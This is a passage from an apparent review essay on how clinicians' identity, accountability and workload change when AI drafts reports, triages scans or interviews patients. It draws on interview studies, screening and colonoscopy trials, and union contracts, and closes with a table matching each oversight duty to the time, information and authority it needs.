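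AI affects these four claims unequally. In the head CT example, the bleeding detector takes over part of the judgment, because it finds some bleeds that the radiologist would have missed. The radiologist also loses some discretion if the hospital runs the software on every scan. Care for the patient remains, although the two may never meet. The duty to answer for the report doesn't shrink. As the software improves, that duty could become a larger part of what it means to be a radiologist, and it would be an uncomfortable thing to take pride in if the software had done most of the reading.

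### What clinicians still claim as their own

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians at eight institutions. People from every profession insisted that AI should support their judgment, not replace it, but they had different kinds of judgment in mind. A surgeon described decisions that change within seconds during an operation, while a nurse described watching how a patient in pain breathes and shifts in bed.

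A radiologist in the same study, whose work is much closer to what AI already does, was more willing to use it. The radiologist had read that some systems match specialists on particular chest CT findings, and would use them "with my eyes open and my hand still on the report." The radiologist claimed control over what the report said, but did not claim to detect more than the software did.

Doctors in the United States also stressed that they know the patient. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 of them a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it. One pointed out that the best drug on paper may be useless to a patient who has dementia and can't remember three doses a day, or to one who has no car to get to the pharmacy. The patient's chart may include none of this. That is a good reason to keep a doctor involved today,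 but a program that talks to patients could also ask about memory and transport. The doctor's advantage would then depend on patients telling a person things they wouldn't tell a machine.

For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one US health system about hypothetical cases, including a therapy chatbot and a program that predicts suicide risk. One psychiatrist doubted that trusting an app could teach a patient to trust other people, but thought an app might reach people who find therapy too frightening to begin.

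Many of these doctors also hoped AI would take over paperwork and routine cases, and one family doctor hoped it would "cut out doctors when they're not needed." Their identity didn't depend on keeping every task. Stroud's team held the interviews in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and doctors may be less relaxed now that AI can do more of the interesting work.

### When responsibility is a burden

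Clinicians in Jordan, the United States and the UK expected to answer for decisions that AI had influenced, but many thought others should answer too. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 25 staff at one National Health Service trust in the UK and held focus groups with another 15. Of these 40 people, 28 said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes and 23 said developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 said both.

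Those answers are compatible, since a doctor can accept the largest share of responsibility and still object to carrying all of it. But the 28 may not all be clinicians accepting responsibility for themselves, because the participants included developers and administrators, and only six were doctors.

Stroud and colleagues found doctors divided over whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for bad AI advice. The Jordanian clinicians knew of no law in their country that settled the question. Many said they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

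This fear can stop doctors from doing things they see as part of their job. The doctors Mansi and colleagues interviewed wanted to report the tool's errors so that their colleagues wouldn't repeat them. But they were used to electronic records in which a click on an official drug warning serves as documentation that the doctor has reviewed the risk. They didn't know whether opening the AI's explanation, or ticking a box to correct it, could count against them in the same way. One doctor worried about becoming liable for system errors they failed to catch, and would email the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button.

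Another doctor in the study didn't want patients to know that AI had helped, because it might suggest the doctor was "no better than the computer." This wish to protect professional standing conflicts with the openness toward patients that American medical boards expect.

The doctor whose words gave the paper its title said they would still be entirely responsible for a prescription, but felt much more comfortable prescribing after talking to the patient's specialist and recording the conversation.

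In *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 77.7% of 202 nurses were concerned about their responsibility if AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 73.8% were concerned about their responsibility if they dismissed a correct one.

### When responsibility brings standing

Some nurses welcome the extra responsibility. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed 16 nurses at a hospital for blood diseases in Tianjin, China. For six months their patients had asked a chatbot questions, and the nurses had then read the conversations, corrected mistakes and filled gaps. All 16 said that nurses remained accountable for the quality of what patients learned. One said, "Greater responsibility means greater professional value." Another said that nurses are responsible for quality problems because they still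 have the power to decide.

Checking conversations took time, however, and a nurse with two years' experience could hardly keep up with the questions patients now asked. The nurses may have emphasized the positive side, since they had helped deliver the trial and their interviewer had helped coordinate it.

An intensive care nurse in Jordan told Abu Assab and colleagues that "nurses carry risk but not authority." She said she wouldn't know how to object if a doctor gave an order based on AI advice that she thought was wrong.

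The Tianjin nurses could correct the chatbot, while the Jordanian nurse felt unable to challenge the doctor. Perhaps responsibility gives people standing when they can change the result, and is mostly a burden when they can't. A few quotations from two countries can't prove this, but nurses elsewhere reason in the same way. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul, who treated authority and accountability as inseparable. One argued that nurses who question even doctors' orders can't simply do what a program says. On this view, Costa's position is demeaning because she has to answer for a queue and a program she can't change.

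### What a year with AI does

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied a North American hospital system during its first year with an AI program that plans radiation treatment for cancer. The study came closer to showing how people's view of themselves changes as they use AI, which one interview can't do.

| Study | Who took part | What AI they were talking about | When researchers heard from them |
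|---|---|---|---|
| Stroud and colleagues | 42 US doctors | Hypothetical cases | Once |
| Mansi and colleagues | 19 US doctors | A mock-up that didn't respond to clicks | Once |
| Sengul and colleagues | 38 nurses in Istanbul | Imagined scenarios; most rarely used AI | Once |
| Abu Assab and colleagues | 22 clinicians in Jordan | Tools some had used and others only imagined | Once |
| Nouis and colleagues | 40 UK hospital staff | Various tools at their hospitals | Once |
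| Tang and colleagues | 16 nurses in Tianjin | A chatbot their patients had used for six months | Once, afterwards |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 42 radiation oncology staff | A planning program in daily use | At several points in one year |

The 42 staff were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff think aloud in 52 sessions at work. Some people took part in several activities, but apparently no one gave more than one interview.

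Planning became 15% faster, and at first staff called the program a "teammate" or an "assistant." Later, some feared becoming "AI babysitters" or button-pushers. They worried less about losing their jobs than about keeping jobs that required little of their skill. One participant asked what the point of all that training would be if the job was only to sign off. If that happened, the responsible professional would still sign, but without exercising the judgment that the signature is supposed to represent.

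The mood improved somewhat after the researchers added a display of colleagues' decisions about earlier plans and their reasons. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues fix the AI's mistakes because it showed that people were still needed.

This is the best evidence here on how identity changes, but the study had no comparison hospital without the program. Its workshops asked people to draw their changing relationship with AI, which may have encouraged them to dwell on what they were losing. The participant codes are also inconsistent (one speaker is a doctor in the text and a physicist in the list of participants), so it is hard to tell whether the professions reacted differently.

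### Who feels threatened?

Identity threat occurs when people see an experience as likely to harm the value or meaning of an identity, or their ability to act on it. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) measured identity threat in 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. The average score was 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5.

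That figure probably overstates the threat. Of the six statements behind it, respondents agreed most strongly (3.93) that AI will require doctors to keep updating their skills, which most doctors have to do anyway. Without that statement, the average falls to about 2.97, just below the middle of the scale. Agreement that AI would make medical expertise less unique was only 2.82.

Students felt about 0.7 standard deviations more threatened than clinicians, although the two groups expected similar changes from AI. Perhaps students worry more because they haven't yet had patients who depend on them. People who expected AI to improve medical work didn't feel significantly less threatened, so showing doctors that a program works well may do little to reassure them about their own role.

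Nursing students may get little help with this from their teachers. *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation*, a review of 119 publications on generative AI in nursing education, found that only 12 explicitly addressed professional identity and only six discussed nurses' responsibility to question or override an algorithm when a patient's welfare requires it.

Feeling threatened by AI doesn't seem to have much effect on whether people intend to use it. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a statistical model explained 78.3% of the variation in people's intentions without identity threat and 78.7% with it. Widespread use therefore doesn't show that a hospital's staff are comfortable with AI.

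AI may threaten a profession's identity less if that identity also rests on work the software doesn't do. *R-AI-diographers* describes the identity of radiographers, who take the scans, as a combination of technical skill and patient care. If software takes over some of the technical work, radiographers still meet patients. Radiologists and pathologists often don't meet them, so they might be more reluctant to give up the final report.

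None of these studies covers lawyers, whose experience may differ. Senior lawyers have long signed work that juniors drafted, so signing an AI draft may not trouble them much. Junior lawyers could lose more, because many of them learn through drafting to become the person who signs.

### Protecting patients or protecting territory?

The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August, tries to define what remains of the doctor's role as AI takes over tasks. It lists five enduring responsibilities:

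- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes preparing future doctors

The framework is explicitly not meant to preserve every task doctors do today. It treats accountability as part of clinical judgment instead of listing it separately, which is sensible because a doctor who exercised no judgment has little to explain.

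A critic could still see the framework as a way for doctors to protect their territory. The last three responsibilities give doctors influence over how other people work. Doctors would also help decide which duties they keep and which can go to other staff, patients or technology, and they have a conflict of interest in deciding how much of their own work to give up. The argument from accountability can also become circular. If the law lets only doctors answer for a decision, saying that only doctors can answer for it proves little. Nurses, pharmacists or software might do some of the work just as safely and more cheaply.

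Patients may want a person who answers to them. The American Medical Association asserts that patients will keep relying on physicians for accountability, but it cites no survey. The UK interviews didn't include patients, so staff had to guess at their views. Some staff thought patients would worry about unexplained results, as they themselves did, and others thought patients would care more about a quick diagnosis.

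The public surveys discussed earlier offer some indirect support. People worried about doctors who don't question AI, and they reacted less strongly to an injury involving AI if the doctor had worked closely with the AI. Both results suggest that people value a doctor who thinks about the case, with no sign that a signature alone would satisfy them.

But patients in those surveys didn't have to choose between an answerable doctor and a service that was faster, cheaper or more accurate. The surveys also didn't show that the answerable person must be a doctor. One of the Tianjin nurses might do just as well for advice about living with a blood disease. A better survey would describe a real choice, such as waiting three weeks for a doctor to renew a prescription or having software renew it today, with a named pharmacist to call if something went wrong.

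The liability shield that the AMA wants for doctors complicates its case, because critics could say that doctors want authority without liability. The AMA could fairly answer that a doctor who pays no damages can still explain a decision to the patient and face a licensing board. This holds only if the doctor knows enough about the decision to explain it. A radiologist who glanced at an AI draft and approved it could tell the family that she signed the report, but she couldn't explain its finding of no bleeding.

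## How can jobs be designed so that the responsible person has real control?

A radiologist who glances at an AI draft before signing it may be careless, like Dr. Ahmed, or overloaded, like Dr. Costa. Telling her to be more careful helps only if she is careless, and if she is overloaded, someone has to change the job.

Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, apply decades of psychological research on how job design affects workers to automation and AI. People tend to do better at work when they have some autonomy, use a variety of skills, get feedback on their results, have contact with other people and face demands they can manage. A job that consists of checking AI output can lack all of these.

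Reviewers have less autonomy when they can't choose the program, the pace or the order of cases. In a 1990 study of factory machines that Parker and Grote describe, the machines ran better and their operators had higher well-being when the operators could deal with problems themselves instead of leaving them to specialists. The difference was largest where the work was least predictable, and hospital work is often unpredictable.

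Skill can suffer when a machine takes over the easy parts of a job. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 that the hard parts can then become harder, because the person who has to step in knows less about what has been happening. She also observed that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In Stockholm, one in 218 of the head scans that Aidoc left unflagged contained a bleed. A radiologist who read only those scans, at six minutes each, would read for an average of almost 22 hours between bleeds.

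But the same technology can produce quite different jobs. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners in the 1980s, the technologists who ran them gained influence in one, while the radiologists stayed more central in the other. So hospitals have some choice in how they design these jobs, and Parker and Grote report a useful standard: people should be accountable for a process only if they can understand, predict and influence it. This standard resembles the philosophers' conditions for blame, but managers can apply it before anyone gets hurt.

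### Forty notes a day

Suppose a doctor signs 40 AI-drafted notes a day. Checking them takes about 13 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 80 minutes at two minutes each. Twenty seconds is enough to notice that a note describes the wrong patient, but probably not to compare its drug list with what the patient said.

The software saves more than the extra 67 minutes, but the clinic may already have filled the saved time with more patients. Suppose the doctor used to see 33 patients a day, with 12 minutes for each visit and three for writing the note, which comes to eight and a quarter hours. The clinic bought the software, assumed that a note now takes 20 seconds, and added seven patients. The doctor now spends eight hours seeing 40 patients and 13 minutes on notes, and goes home at the same time as before.

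On this schedule, a doctor who spends two minutes checking each note finishes more than an hour late. If the clinic had allowed for those two minutes, the day would have fitted 35 patients, which is two more than before the software instead of seven more. The clinic gets the other five appointments by scheduling no time for checking, while the doctor remains responsible for what the notes contain.

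The figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever a clinic has already raised its productivity targets to use up the time saved. Doctors then have to take the time for checking out of patients' visits or their own evenings. The clinic should measure how long a proper check takes before it sets the target, because removing appointments later is much harder.

A quicker compromise is to check some notes more carefully than others. Spending two minutes on each of the ten notes that change a drug or a dose, and 20 seconds on each of the other 30, would take half an hour. But if the software left a new drug out of a note, that note would get only the 20-second check.

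### Which cases should a person read?

Breast screening provides the best evidence that a hospital can save professionals' time and still have a person look at every case. In European programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to this double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also highlighted suspicious spots for the radiologists.

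ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in interim results. That means about 1,120 readings for every 1,000 women instead of 2,000. In the final results, published in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

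The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, although news reports called it a 12% reduction. The uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure and may have been better.

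A radiologist read every woman's scan, so nobody had to answer for a case they never saw. But a radiologist who read a low-risk scan alone no longer had a colleague to catch anything they missed. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and less experienced ones might rely on that colleague more. The trial also doesn't show what would happen if a hospital used the 44% saving to make each radiologist read faster.

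A bolder design sends people only the cases the program is unsure about. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions. At each step, the program gives a probability for every option, such as a possible diagnosis or ordering a test. It got 86.5% of the diagnoses right overall, and 98.5% in the half of cases where it was most confident.

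That works out to about four errors in the confident half and 70 in the uncertain half. Doctors who reviewed only the uncertain half would see about 95% of the errors, but nobody would check the other four. The doctors' work would also be harder, because about a quarter of the diagnoses they reviewed would be wrong and few cases would be easy. A schedule that allowed the old average time per case would therefore give them too little time. The test used past records of patients who had one of 12 diseases, and a real emergency department would see a wider range of cases.

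Decision2Care's log could help with the first two parts of Parker and Grote's standard, understanding and predicting. For one patient, the probability of a blood clot in the lungs rose from 45% after an abdominal scan to 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can also remove a test result and rerun the program within seconds to see whether the diagnosis changes. This is more informative than a written justification, which may leave out what determined the decision.

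### Reviewing a history that AI has taken

Google has tried two ways of supervising AMIE, its AI for medical conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested the first with 100 patients at a Boston clinic, who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to. This is very cautious, but it takes up one doctor for the whole conversation, and another still has to see the patient.

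The clinic sent that second doctor a transcript and summary before the visit, but in 16 of 60 surveys, the doctor had had no chance to review the summary in time. When a resident saw the patient, the clinic sent the transcript to the resident, because residents there work with several senior doctors in no predictable pattern. The senior doctor with final oversight of the treatment plan therefore didn't automatically get the AI's output.

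In the second arrangement, the doctor reviews the case after the AI has interviewed the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

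Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. g-AMIE handled each case, as did an early-career doctor and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors didn't know who had taken the history, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Independent doctors rated g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans above those of both human groups. Supervising g-AMIE took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

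The supervisors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved the diagnosis in four of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the supervisors and the independent raters may have wanted different things from a note, which could partly explain this result. The supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. But the raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and they usually complained about how the supervisor had edited the notes.

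In interviews, the supervisors said they found reviewing mentally tiring, and g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human ones. The supervisors also wanted a way to contact the patient directly. One question to a patient can settle whether the pain started before or after a meal, but in this study supervisors could only search the transcript or order a new consultation. Shorter notes and a way to ask such questions might have helped patients more than further editing.

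### What the reviewer sees and can change

One popular proposal is to have professionals make their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) argues that most "decision support" gives doctors a finished conclusion, which competes with their judgment instead of supporting it. The paper gives the example of two patients, one getting sicker and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A program that uses only those measurements makes the same prediction for both. A tool that showed how each patient was changing would give the doctor information to reason with.

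Their argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may impress jurors, but Everett and colleagues' clinicians did no better that way. It also takes as much time as working without AI, so a hospital that bought the software to save time is unlikely to require this order for every case. The hospital could instead hide the AI's output at first in, say, one case in ten. Professionals would keep some practice at judging unaided, and the hospital would learn how often they and the program disagree.

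Professionals who answer for a program's output are entitled to know its error rates, which are easy to provide, but it is less clear whether knowing them helps anyone catch an error. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid sometimes failed, and still missed 40% of the events it didn't flag. A radiologist can use a warning about a particular kind of case, such as very small bleeds, to decide where to look harder, but can't use an overall error rate that way.

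Asking doctors to record why they overrode the AI gives the hospital useful evidence, but it makes agreeing quicker than overriding, as the FSMB's policy does. A hospital could reduce this difference in time by offering a short menu of reasons and by asking for a reason in a random sample of cases where the doctor agreed. How the hospital uses the records also matters. Parker and Grote cite a recommendation to use electronic monitoring of staff for learning and not for deterrence.

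Hospitals can most easily forget the part of Parker and Grote's standard thatSays people need authority to refuse or stop a tool, because it requires nothing of them until somebody uses it. This authority can also be partial, allowing people to adjust a tool without rejecting it. In an experiment that Parker and Grote describe, people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts trusted it more, performed better and were more satisfied with the work. Similarly, a radiologist might be allowed to lower the alert threshold for a patient who takes blood thinners.

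More human control isn't always safer, though. Parker and Grote also mention an experiment in which a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two that left them in ultimate control. If a hospital finds that one of its programs is safer without human intervention, it should probably stop asking someone to sign for each result. Some of the researchers Parker and Grote cite would then move accountability to the system's designers and the organization that runs it.

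Professionals often get no feedback on outcomes because the outcomes appear much later and somewhere else. A woman whose mammogram looked clear may go to another clinic with a lump 18 months afterwards. According to ecancer, radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers (those found between screenings) on the previous mammogram. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, that would be roughly 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers. Sending those mammograms back to the radiologists who read them, with the AI's score, would show them what both they and the program had missed. In factories, one attempt to give operators more control over complex machines failed until they also received better feedback.

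### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

All these designs assume that the professional can still do the work without AI. Professionals may lose that ability when a machine does the task for them, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen, which are growths that may turn into cancer.

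Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

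It is far from certain that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centers introduced AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted that the centers had made other major changes at the same time.

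The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behavior. They also found a bigger drop in centers that started with higher detection rates. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because unusually high rates tend to fall even if nothing changes.

Two other studies found no deskilling. In one of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept their high detection rates. If the doctors moved between rooms, they got regular practice without AI, which may be why they kept their skills.

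Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and in 27.2% after they lost it. But the study was too small to rule out a serious loss. The uncertainty range for these doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as the Polish result.

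Employers have to weigh any deskilling against the benefit of AI while it is working. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies on US veterans. Detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. A hospital could reasonably accept some deskilling in return for that improvement, provided the AI rarely fails.

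These colonoscopy studies, however, measured how well doctors work when the AI is off. The professional who signs for the result needs a slightly different skill, which is noticing what the AI overlooks while it is on. That skill could fade even if their skill at working without it doesn't.

Airlines faced a similar problem earlier. Pilots' manual flying deteriorated as they relied more on autopilots, so regulators recommended regular manual flying and simulator training. A hospital could likewise switch the AI off for some of each doctor's cases and compare the results. Patients in those cases might get slightly worse care, so the hospital would have to keep the number of cases small or have a colleague read them again with AI.

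### How trainees learn when AI does the routine cases

Trainees may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors may lose. Parker and Grote describe research by Matthew Beane on surgical robots, which let senior surgeons do more of each operation themselves. Residents did more of the routine tasks, and when they got to operate, they worked under closer supervision and harsher criticism. They finished their training with the legal authority to perform robotic surgery but without the skill to do it.

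In Norway, seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they stopped. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement, though three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors seem to have done better with AI but learned little from it.

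Sending people only the difficult cases could also limit what trainees learn. If Stockholm's residents had read only the 198 scans that Aidoc flagged, 80% of them would have contained a bleed, compared with 4.5% of all the scans. The residents would have learned very little about the range of normal brains and would never have seen the 17 bleeds that Aidoc missed, which are the cases a future radiologist most needs to recognize if the job is to catch the program's errors.

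Trainees therefore need a supply of ordinary cases to read before they see the AI's output, and somebody has to pay for the time. A hospital could use old scans with known outcomes, which put no patient at risk and allow immediate feedback. Letting staff reorganize the work can also help. In another study of surgical robots, a resident who wanted time at the controls asked a senior nurse to take over as assistant at the operating table. The nurse became very good at it and pushed for nurses to do more. This eventually freed the resident to sit beside the surgeon and learn, and gave the nurses more skilled work than they had before the robot.

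### What unions have bargained for

An individual nurse or doctor can rarely insist on more time to check AI output, but a union can try to put it in a contract. Nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026, and limits on AI were among their demands. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the agreements that followed included its first contract safeguards against AI. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has published a list of rights concerning AI, including the right to exercise professional judgment.

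The British Medical Association, the main union for UK doctors, has called for staff to have training and a say in how hospitals introduce AI, and for clearer rules on legal liability. Employers can ignore these policy positions until they become part of an agreement.

General safeguards are also hard to enforce, because a hospital can say it respects professional judgment while giving nobody the time to use it. California's nurse staffing law is a better model. It limits the number of patients per nurse, to five on an ordinary medical ward for example, and anyone on the ward can count them. A contract could cap the number of AI drafts a doctor signs in an hour, or protect staff from discipline for stopping a program in good faith. Unions also want to protect jobs, so they may oppose some tools that would help patients. A cap on drafts is less likely to block such tools, since the hospital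 can still use the software and the cap limits only how fast people must check the drafts.

### What each duty requires

An employer could go through the following table before making anyone responsible for AI output. If the employer can't fill one of the gaps, it should change the duty or take on that part of the responsibility itself.

| Duty | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
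| Check and sign AI drafts | Measured minutes per draft, set aside before anyone fixes a productivity target | The scan, recording or records behind the draft, and the kinds of error the program tends to make | To rewrite or reject a draft, and to slow the queue |
| Give an independent opinion | As long as the task takes without AI | The case, with the AI's output hidden at first | To disagree without a penalty |
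| Handle cases the AI escalates | More than the old average per case | Why the program was unsure, and the patient's data | To question the patient, order tests or call a colleague |
| Explain why they followed or overrode the AI | Seconds for routine cases, minutes for serious disagreements | A log of what the AI showed and when | To record an honest reason and report faults safely |
| Supervise cases they don't see | Regular hours for samples and follow-up | Random samples, totals and patients' outcomes | To change the threshold, stop the program and recall patients |
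| Stay able to work without AI | Regular cases or simulations with the AI off | Their own results with and without it | To switch it off for practice |
| Train the next professional | Teaching time, and ordinary cases for the trainee | The trainee's own answer before the AI's | To hold back cases from automation |
| Answer to a patient after harm | Time to investigate and to meet the family | The logs, the workload that day and the developer's explanation | To bring in the managers who set up the work |
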